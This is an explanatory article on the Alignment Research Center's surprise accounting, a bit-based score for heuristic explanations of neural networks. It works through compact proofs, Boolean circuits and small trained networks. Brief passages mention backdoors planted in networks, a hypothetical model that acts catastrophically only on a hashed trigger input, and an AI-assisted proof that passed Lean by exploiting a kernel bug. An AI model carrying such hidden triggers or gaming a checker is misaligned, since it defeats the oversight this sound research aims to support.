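# Surprise accounting: the Alignment Research Center's measure of how good a heuristic explanation is

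## Proofs about neural networks and ARC's alternative to them

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of how a neural network behaves. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behavior given the explanation, both measured in bits. A lower total means a better explanation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work on AI alignment, set out the method in June 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

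Surprise here has its information-theoretic meaning. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and three heads in a row have a surprise of 3 bits.

The method grew out of two older lines of research, mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from a trained network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) what algorithm the network runs. They usually explain it in words and diagrams, and there is no agreed test of whether such an explanation is good enough. In formal verification, researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. For neural networks, they have mostly proved local properties, such as that small changes to one particular input do not change the output. ARC wanted to combine the two by understanding a network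 precisely enough to check that it will not behave dangerously in situations nobody has tried. It funded an experiment that joined the two fields directly.

### The Compact Proofs experiment

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a toy task called max-of-k, which is to output the largest of k whole numbers between 0 and 63. They set k to 4, the largest value for which checking every input was still practical. Each model had one layer with one attention head, the component that decides how much weight each item of the input gets. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

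The researchers then found that the attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the list hardly matters. Accuracy did not drop when the researchers deleted the part of the attention computation that depends on position.

They turned this account into proofs. Each proof establishes a lower bound on the share of all inputs that a given model gets right. The number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound is used as a proxy for the length of the proof.

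The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues showed that a model of this design must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last, and one other). That cuts the number of cases from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. The sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over triples. They treat parts of the model separately, assume the worst case for each, and in some versions replace a large matrix with a simple approximation plus a limit on the error.

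| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, two matrices approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic, cheapest as models grow | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points higher. The bounds drop quickly for proofs that use less computation than the cubic one. The empty proof takes no computation and shows only that the model is at least 0% accurate.

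Understanding a model improves the trade-off between a proof's length and the tightness of its bound. The researchers counted the free parameters that each proof leaves to be filled in by checking, and found about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the proofs that need less computation. They also found that, among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted their account more closely. That correlation is moderate (R² of 0.41 where it is clearest), but it is why *Compact Proofs* matters beyond its toy task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the technique as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however someone came by it, on both accuracy and simplicity. ARC drew much the same lesson. The two parts of surprise accounting correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so one can add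 them.

### Why ARC does not expect proofs to scale

Despite having paid for this work, ARC regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run. Hilton gives two reasons.

One problem with proofs is that worst-case errors accumulate. A proof has to cover every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behavior in question. Each interaction leaves an error term, and a prover who does not know how the errors combine has to assume that they combine as badly as possible. The max-of-4 models already show this effect. Their attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together. Slides on the project from the Topos Institute (2024) put one error in that product at about 1.8 when it is computed exactly, but at about 97 when it is bounded step by step without working out the full product. The accuracy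 bound that follows from the larger figure is worthless. The actual errors largely cancel, as random errors tend to, but nobody has a short proof that they must.

Hilton's other, more general reason is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Many mathematical facts seem to be true only because nothing special is going on. Hilton's examples from 2024 include the normality of π (the claim that every string of digits turns up in π as often as it would in a random sequence) and the Collatz conjecture. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) still listed it as open in October 2026. A September 2026 manuscript by Lech Mazur offers a proof of a weaker result, that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach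 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. ProofAtlas, which hosts the manuscript, lists the formal, computer-checked version as a candidate whose acceptance review is still open. If ARC is right, a large network contains many small facts of this kind, in which two components just happen not to interfere with each other, and a proof would have to establish every one that bears on the result.

The experiment gives only limited support for this, because it covers one-layer models on one toy task, and some of the looseness in the bounds comes from the proof techniques tried so far. The "algebraic trick" in the table splits a term into its average and its deviation from the average before assuming the worst, which doubles the proved accuracy for the same amount of computation. More such tricks may exist. The Topos slides also list fine-tuning as a possible remedy, which would mean changing the model to suit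 the proof. However, Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why noise fails to compound across layers, and they suggest moving from worst-case to heuristic guarantees. Their funding means they are not quite independent sources on this question.

ARC's alternative gives up a major advantage of proofs. A proved bound of 95% stays true whatever the provers overlooked, whereas one piece of missed structure can overturn the whole conclusion of a heuristic explanation. A backdoor deliberately planted in a network is exactly the sort of structure that people miss. In practice, a proof's guarantee also depends on the software that checks it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed the proof checker Lean only by exploiting a bug, according to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian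 in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a reduced version of the problem, but a missed correlation in a heuristic explanation can't be fixed until somebody notices it.

### Assuming no structure until someone points it out

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation (or heuristic argument), which is a best guess about a quantity that assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out, and that can be revised when someone points out more. ARC later began calling nearly the same thing a mechanistic estimate.

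The digits of π are the simplest case. We know of no reason for π to favor any digit, so we treat its digits as uniformly random and estimate that 1/10 of them are 0s. This estimate is not a proof, and it would change if someone found a pattern in the digits.

ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image-recognition network, a neuron that responds to curves in an early layer feeds a neuron that responds to curves in a later layer, and the weights between them look as they should if the first helps drive the second. A proof that it does would also have to rule out a third neuron, an "anti-early curve detector", that cancels the signal. Researchers assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

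Both examples use the presumption of independence, a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. When we know nothing about how two factors relate, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages: E[ab] = E[a]E[b]. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The default estimate of E[ab] is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we learn that a and b are always equal, their covariance is 1/4, and adding it raises the estimate to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

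Number theorists use the same rule on twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by larger primes lowers that chance, leaving the estimate about 30% higher than independence alone would give. For neighbors x and x + 1, assuming independence predicts infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbors is even. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the probability attached to a heuristic estimate accounts for bad luck but not for the chance that someone has overlooked a reason the estimate is wrong.

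Even so, the rule applies widely. They sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures, though they asked readers not to take this figure too seriously.

They could not supply a general procedure. A proof checker takes a statement and a proof and returns true, false or no verdict. The counterpart they wanted, a heuristic estimator, would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it and always return a number. They listed six properties it should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates; any proof should have a counterpart that the estimator respects; irrelevant arguments should change nothing; and unrelated quantities should be presumed independent. A simple estimator can easily fail the first of these. If it takes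 the midpoint between the proved limits on a quantity, and A and B are unknown bits, it puts each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) at 1/2. Those estimates sum to 2, although the four quantities always sum to 1. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also did not expect even a good one to improve with every argument, since a valid argument can move an estimate further from the truth.

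### A heuristic estimate for max-of-k

Even without a general procedure, one can build an estimate by hand for a particular network. Gabriel Wu did this for a max-of-k transformer while visiting ARC, in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024). The calculation follows the model's computation from input to output, but uses probability distributions instead of actual numbers, and summarizes each distribution by the averages of its ten deciles. Wu could compute some of the distributions almost exactly. Where the calculation combines two quantities whose relation is unknown, it treats them as independent. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms that the proof has to bound.

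For a fully trained model, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. The cubic proof, by comparison, gives a lower bound of 95.31% on accuracy for models whose true accuracy averages 99.92%.

The two results are not exactly comparable. Wu's model takes ten numbers, all different, which makes more than 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to check by brute force. Wu also measured "soft accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, whereas Gross and colleagues counted right answers. And the model is so good that guessing 100% would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points. Wu's second test is more informative. Wu made 100 copies of the model, added random noise to every parameter, which made them worse by varying amounts, and compared the estimate with sampled accuracy for each copy. The estimates followed the real values but were about 2.5 percentage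 points too high on average. That gap is still smaller than the one the cubic proof leaves, though on different models. But overestimates are the errors that matter most for safety, and a proved lower bound cannot be too high.

Wu had not yet worked out the estimate's score under surprise accounting, but strongly suspected that the argument exceeded the allowance of roughly one bit for each of the model's parameters. An estimate can be very accurate and still rely on too many unexplained facts to count as a good explanation by ARC's standards.

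ARC has two uses in mind for explanations that pass. One is low probability estimation, which uses the explanation to estimate the chance of a failure so rare that random testing would probably never find it. The other is mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses an explanation of how a model normally produces its outputs to flag an output produced by a different mechanism, even when the output looks ordinary.

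## The two parts of the score, worked through on a Boolean circuit

The score of a heuristic explanation is a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation measures how unlikely the facts it relies on were, counting only those that could have turned out otherwise. A fact that had an even chance of being false adds 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation is what remains. It is minus the log of the probability that someone who knows the explanation, and assumes no other structure, would give to the observed behavior.

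The max-of-4 experiment had two corresponding measures, proof length and tightness of the bound, but the first was an operation count and the second a percentage, so nobody could say whether the cubic proof was better or worse than brute force. Surprise accounting measures both parts in bits, so one can add them and rank any two explanations of the same behavior. Moving bits from one part to the other doesn't improve the total. For example, "explaining" a model by listing all its outputs leaves no surprise in those outputs, but every entry in the list adds bits to the explanation.

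Hilton first described the surprise of the explanation as the number of times it worked out "for no apparent reason". A reader suggested it would be clearer to count the things that must hold about a circuit for the explanation to describe it. Hilton agreed, but had chosen the original wording because explanations can contain redundant facts, and each fact should be counted only once. If an explanation already settles what some part of a circuit outputs, checking that output on a particular input adds no surprise.

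Another reader thought surprise accounting resembled the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose the model that gives the shortest description of a dataset. Hilton replied that the basic idea is the same but the problem is different. Given a complicated circuit that always outputs TRUE, a statistician following that principle would replace it with a simpler one that ignores its inputs. Surprise accounting is for explaining why the complicated circuit always outputs TRUE.

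### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves receive the same inputs. Each half is a tree of seven AND or OR gates. Four gates take the inputs in pairs, two combine the results, and one combines those. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. NOT gates sit on some of the wires in no obvious order, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

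With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and each adds one bit because its output is treated as a fair coin flip between TRUE and FALSE. A brute-force proof would also check 256 cases.

One very simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Noticing this adds 1 bit to the total, because Hilton treats AND and OR as equally likely. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 outputs carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. The total is 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits, almost 150 fewer than with no explanation. This is still far from a proof, because the circuit could output FALSE on a quarter of its inputs and the explanation would still hold.

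The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 pairs, and the two wires into the final OR make a fifteenth. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In all later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs had an even chance of breaking this pattern, so the pattern adds 15 bits of surprise to the 1 bit for the final OR.

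To see what the 15 bits buy, follow the correlation between counterparts. In the first layer it is −1, since one wire carries some input x and its counterpart carries NOT x. Hilton gives the later values as −0.5, −0.25 and, at the final gate, −0.125, and leaves the precise argument to the reader. Here it is. Write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. A gate with inputs a and b then outputs

g = (a + b + s(ab − 1))/2

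where s is +1 for an AND gate and −1 for an OR gate. (If a is TRUE and b is FALSE, for example, this comes to −s, which is FALSE for AND and TRUE for OR.) The counterpart gate has inputs a′ and b′ and type s′. Nobody has yet noticed any pattern in the gate types, so we take s and s′ to be independent, with an average of zero. When we multiply the two outputs and average, every term with an s or s′ in it vanishes, which leaves

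E[gg′] = (E[aa′] + E[bb′] + E[ab′] + E[a′b])/4

The last two terms are zero, because a and b′ depend on different circuit inputs, as do a′ and b. All these signals average zero, so the correlation between two of them is their average product. If a and a′ have correlation ρ, and so do b and b′, the result is 2ρ/4 = ρ/2. NOT gates on both wires of a pair flip both signs, so the product doesn't change. Each layer of gates therefore halves the correlation, and three layers take it from −1 to −0.125.

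The first halving is easier to see by considering the types of counterpart gates. If the types are opposite, the outputs are always opposite, so their product is −1. If the types are the same, the outputs agree half the time, so their average product is 0. For example, if one AND gate receives x and y and another receives NOT x and NOT y, both output FALSE when x and y differ, and they disagree when x and y are equal. Counterpart gates are equally likely to have the same type or opposite types, so the overall average is −1/2.

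The final OR outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which has probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875. So it outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs of gates, which adds 7 bits. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half by De Morgan's laws, one of which is that NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). To negate a whole tree, one swaps ANDs and ORs throughout and flips the inputs at the start, which is why the NOT gates differ only in the first layer. The final OR receives a value and its opposite, so its output is always TRUE. This explanation leaves nothing about the output unexplained, and it is also a proof.

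| What the explanation relies on | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR, pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR, pattern of all gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In this example, we knew from the start that the output is always TRUE. A commenter on the post objected that for a real model, we usually want to find out whether some bad behavior ever happens. Hilton replied that we can start with a weaker fact that sampling can support, such as that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best explanation of that fact, and it shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on the remaining inputs too.

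### Small gains that lead to large ones

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the score and removes 15.08. On its own it barely improves the score, but without it the pattern of AND and OR gates would not complete the explanation. Hilton notes that the small improvement prepares for a larger one. The post does not say so, but a search that keeps only large improvements could discard the NOT pattern and stay at 107 bits.

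That matters because ARC wants to find explanations automatically. ARC sketches a plan in which researchers start with a generic explanation that has free parameters, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of wires. While the model is still training, they adjust these parameters to reduce total surprise, using gradient descent (the method of many small improvements by which neural networks learn). ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to hope this is feasible. If each small change to a model needs only an equally small change to its explanation, finding the explanation should be no harder than finding the model. ARC presents this as a plausible conjecture, and the conjecture does not guarantee that every small change to the explanation will bring a visible improvement.

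In the circuit, though, the plateau depends on the order in which we notice things. Suppose we work backwards from the final OR, noticing the gate types and NOT gates of each layer together. We first notice that the two gates feeding the final OR are of opposite types and that the NOT gates on their output wires match. These facts take 2 bits to specify and bring the total from 107.25 down to 79.7. The same observations one layer further back bring it to 68.0, and another layer to 66.1. Noticing that the NOT gates on the circuit's inputs all differ then brings it to 23. (When counterpart gates are known to be opposite, each layer turns a correlation of ρ into −(1 − ρ)²/4 instead of ρ/2.) Every step now lowers the total, though one saves only 2 bits, so the example is only a mild warning about greedy searches.

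### How surprising is "always TRUE"?

The figure of 256 bits also needs a qualification that Hilton's post leaves out. That figure comes from treating the outputs as 256 independent coin flips, which would give an always-TRUE circuit a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. But a single circuit produces all 256 outputs. If we draw a circuit with this layout at random, flipping a coin for each gate type and each possible NOT gate, it has the full mirror pattern with probability 2⁻²³. Every circuit with that pattern always outputs TRUE, so the probability of drawing an always-TRUE circuit is at least 2⁻²³.

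The actual chance is about 1 in 20, because perfect mirroring is only one of many ways to get such a circuit. For example, if some input reaches the final OR through only OR gates, unchanged in one half and negated in the other, the output is always TRUE whatever the other gates do. To get the exact figure, let p be the probability that two counterpart wires are never both FALSE. For the circuit's input wires, p is 1/2, and each layer of gates turns p into (p² + 2p)/4. Three layers give 0.31, 0.18 and 0.098. The final gate must be an OR, which halves the last figure to 0.049.

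ARC ran into the same problem in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, where it tries to state formally that very surprising facts about circuits always have a reason. ARC's first candidate for a very surprising fact was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. It dropped this candidate partly because random circuits do not behave like random functions. Under some natural ways of sampling circuits, most of them give the same output on every input. ARC switched to reversible circuits, whose gates never lose information and which do seem to behave randomly.

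The 256-bit figure comes from presuming that the outputs are independent until someone points out that they aren't. Heuristic explanations are supposed to work this way, but it makes the drop from 256 to 23 bits look more impressive than it is. The two totals near 107 bits have the same weakness, but the 23-bit total doesn't, because it includes no remaining surprise from the outputs.

### When to stop looking

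An explanation with a total surprise of 23 bits is better than one with 107, but perhaps somebody will find one with 10. Hilton's test compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization used to produce the behavior. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

We can make the comparison for this circuit because Hilton describes how it was built. Hilton chose the 7 gate types in the top half at random, along with whether to put a NOT gate on each of 14 wires. Any choices would have worked, so they involve no optimization. The construction then fixed the 7 gate types in the bottom half, the 15 relations between NOT gates (14 within the halves and 1 at the final gate), and the final OR. That makes 7 + 15 + 1 = 23 binary choices, the same as the score. Hilton acknowledges that the construction might be redundant in some way, or that another pattern might have arisen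 by chance.

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post about very small trained networks, turned this test into a definition of "full understanding". ARC fully understands a model when it has an explanation whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. We just read that number off the circuit, but nobody can do the same for a trained network. It can't exceed the number of bits in the network's weights, though, so an explanation with more total surprise than that can't be a full understanding.

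There is more than one way to count bits of optimization. A well-known definition, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the probability that a random selection would turn out at least as good as the actual result and converts it to bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result took log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. If the goal is "always TRUE", Hilton's circuit took only about 4.3 bits by this measure, since 1 random circuit in 20 would have done as well. This count measures how hard the behavior is to get by luck, whereas the 23 bits measure how narrowly Hilton's recipe restricted the circuit. ARC's phrase about the optimization "used to select the model" fits the recipe better, but people who disagreed about which count to use could also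 disagree about whether the same 23-bit explanation needed more work.

Even if we count by the recipe, a match does not prove that no other explanation has a lower total. The 23-bit explanation counts a full bit for each pair of gates, for the fact that they are of opposite types. But of the four possible combinations of types for a pair, three keep the output TRUE and only one can make it FALSE. (If there are no NOT gates between the pair and the output, the bad combination is two ANDs.) The argument only needs the bad combination to be absent, which adds log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits per pair. With seven such facts in place of the original seven, the total is 16 + 2.9 = 18.9 bits, and the explanation is still a proof. Hilton's test is still a good guide to when further searching is unlikely to gain much.

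### Lookup tables and hash functions

An old question in interpretability is whether a lookup table, a plain list of inputs and outputs, is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorized some facts. Hilton's answer is that it depends on whether any other explanation scores lower. Suppose a network correctly sorts 1,000 numbers into even and odd. A lookup table scores 1,000 bits, and an account of how the network uses the last digit should score far lower, so the table is a poor explanation. If the "correct" labels came from coin flips instead, there would be no rule to find, and the table would be as good as any explanation can be. It would also pass the stopping test, because training would have had to supply about 1,000 bits of optimization to fit the labels.

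Language models contain facts of both sorts. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of "Obama" following "Barack". The reasons for that lie in world history, so within the network it is a brute fact about the training data. A researcher at ARC took the same view in a 2026 comment, arguing that if you draw a function f at random and list pairs of x and f(x), no explanation of the list is shorter than the list itself. The researcher expects planning, memory and inference to be different, because those behaviors follow from mechanisms inside the network that an explanation can describe.

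The best explanation in the circuit example was a proof, but it doesn't have to be. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a faster way to find an input with a given output than trying inputs one by one. If the circuit computed such a function, Hilton would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. That explanation assumes a lack of structure, which is very hard to prove.

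Such an explanation can still be useful for low probability estimation. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when a 256-bit hash of its input equals one particular string. Testers could not realistically find an input that triggers this behavior. But if we treat the hash as random, as ARC proposes, we can estimate the probability of triggering it as 2⁻²⁵⁶ for each input.

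## Scoring explanations of small trained networks

In the AlgZoo post, ARC applied surprise accounting to networks that had learned simple algorithmic tasks. The networks had between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The network is a one-layer recurrent network, which reads the list one number at a time and updates a few hidden neurons at each step:

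h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

Here x is the new number, h holds the values of the hidden neurons (all zero at the start), the two W's are weight matrices, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third matrix turns h into a score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer.

For ARC, explaining a trained model means giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) or, in these examples, its accuracy. The estimate must be deduced from the weights. If a model chooses among ten positions, an accuracy of 10% is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. A description of what the neurons do is only a step towards an explanation until someone uses it to calculate an estimate.

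| Parameters | Hidden neurons | List length | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) | Incomplete |

### The 10-parameter network

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The smallest network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 lists when the numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

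ARC's explanation starts by rescaling the network so that the two input weights become +1 and −1. Since ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z) for any positive k, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by k and dividing all the weights out of it by k leaves the network's output unchanged. The rescaling adds no surprise because it works whatever the weights are, but the signs depend on the weights, so ARC counts them separately.

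The two numbers are x₀ and x₁. At the second step, the first neuron receives −a times its own old value plus c times the second neuron's, and the second neuron receives b times the first neuron's old value plus −d times its own. In the trained network, a and d are between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. Δ is the score for the second position minus the score for the first, and it should be positive when x₀ is the larger number.

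The post leaves out the algebra, but it is short. If x₀ is positive, the neurons hold x₀ and 0 after the first step, then ReLU(x₁ − ax₀) and ReLU(bx₀ − x₁) after the second. Δ is Q times the second value minus P times the first, where P and Q are positive numbers that depend on the output weights. That gives three cases:

| Range of x₁ | Δ |
|---|---|
| Below ax₀ | Q(bx₀ − x₁) |
| Between ax₀ and bx₀ | (Pa + Qb)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
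| Above bx₀ | P(ax₀ − x₁) |

In the first and last cases Δ always has the right sign. The middle case contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so the network is accurate there only if Pa + Qb is almost equal to P + Q. In the trained network the two sums agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹. Negative values of x₀ give three more cases of the same kind.

The error rate follows from this. The network switches its answer along a line tilted about 2⁻¹² radians away from x₀ = x₁, so it is wrong for inputs between the two lines. These inputs form one sliver for positive x₀ and another for negative x₀. Together the slivers take up about 2⁻¹¹ of the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

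ARC adds up the surprise as follows:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer cases | 4 |
| Near-equality in the two middle cases, 11 bits each | 22 |
| Surprise given the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The algebra shows that this tally counts four bits twice. In the first case above, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are Qb and Q, so which is larger depends only on whether b is above 1. The other outer cases work the same way with a, c and d. Each fact should count only once, so the total is about 36 bits. Δ depends only on two differences between the output weights, so two signs are enough for them, which saves another two bits.

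A lower total makes ARC's claim of full understanding easier to support, but the comparison also needs a figure for the optimization that went into the model, which is missing. ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" that optimization, since training probably had to tune the coefficients in the middle cases until they were almost equal. That argument is reasonable for the 22 bits but weaker for the remaining signs and sizes, some of which may have been right before training began. The upper limit set by the weights doesn't help much either, because ten weights take up 320 bits at the common precision of 32 bits each.

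One could check this by drawing random weights from the distribution used to start training and counting how many of the resulting networks do as well as the trained one. If 1 in 2⁴⁰ did, each success would take about a trillion draws, which is feasible for a network this small. The post doesn't include this count, so "full understanding" here depends on a plausible guess about training.

### Why this approach fails on larger networks

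The explanation of the smallest network is close to brute force, since it checks cases one at a time. For the 32-parameter network, ARC no longer considered a pure case-by-case check good enough. It used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat many cases together, and produced two estimates that use different amounts of computation. ARC says these estimates roughly match the efficiency of random sampling, but is less sure that they provide a full understanding.

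The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, because each neuron can be on or off at each step. With 16 neurons and 10 steps, there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most of them can never occur, but the explanation still can't include many cases. At 32 bits per weight, 432 weights take up 13,824 bits, which is more information than training can have put into them. If 14,000 cases each needed a one-bit check, the explanation would already be too surprising to count as a full understanding. Working through that many cases would also take longer than sampling.

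For the 432-parameter network, ARC therefore looked for neurons whose functions it could recognize. The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to M, the largest number so far (or 0 if every number has been negative). When the next number x arrives, neuron 2 becomes M and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M), the amount, if any, by which x exceeds M, so their sum is the new maximum. Three other neurons compare the latest number with a maximum. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole list so far, neuron 6 leaves out the second most recent number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent.

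These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC's hand-built version computes all ten. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that fit no simple pattern, and ARC could not match most of the network's neurons to those in the hand-built version. Even the five descriptions are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors combine. ARC partly understands the network but does not have an adequate estimate of its accuracy.

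Readers of the post got somewhat further. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared (R² = 0.992 overall, but nearer 0.95 on some subsets). That reader explained only part of how the weights produce this, and did not explain how the network stores the position of the second-largest number.

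Martin Keane found that the network is 100% accurate when every number except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the mistakes. Keane also noticed that after a large number arrives, the neurons switch on and off in a fairly stable sequence. One can then merge the remaining steps into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions the two largest numbers could occupy. There are only 90 pairs, so this could avoid the exponential growth. But it leaves out the smaller numbers, which an estimate of the error rate would need. Another commenter asked Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane's follow-up described the linear calculations in more detail but didn't include this estimate.

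### Error for a given amount of computation

ARC has challenged other researchers to produce a mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy that does as well as random sampling on mean squared error for the same amount of computation. ARC doesn't mention bits in the challenge.

Sampling provides a clear standard for judging a mechanistic estimate. If a network's accuracy is p, the estimate from N random lists has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For this network and 1,000 lists, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate would have to be at least as accurate using no more computation than those 1,000 runs. Since an estimate for one network could be close by luck, ARC suggests averaging over many copies with noise added to the weights, as Gabriel Wu did for max-of-k, or over networks trained from different random seeds, which is better but takes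 more computation.

ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it has fully understood a model, but in practice it mostly uses mean squared error, which it finds easier to work with and more relevant to low probability estimation. It also generally expects matching sampling to be easier than full understanding, though it would count even matching sampling as a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network.

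The change goes back to 2025. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organization had previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough. The post proposes one, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, this conjecture says that for every network architecture there is an estimator which, given the weights and some advice about their structure, meets three conditions for any ε:

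- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

The advice can be about as long as the weights, so it could just contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. The advice is too short to contain an answer for each one.

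ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the available argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, because the tests show the outputs for only those 100 inputs and give no structural reason to expect the same from the rest. The estimate can be 1 only if someone explains why the network always outputs 1.

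ARC expects mechanistic estimates to keep up with sampling despite this apparently severe handicap, because sampling can only detect fairly large departures from the default guess, and large departures should have reasons. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. Perhaps several gates share inputs, in which case the advice can specify the correlation. Or perhaps only 10 of the bits matter, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the advice can specify which bits matter, and the estimator can check the combinations itself. If it has time to check only half of them, it can treat the rest as 50/50 and still do slightly better than sampling.

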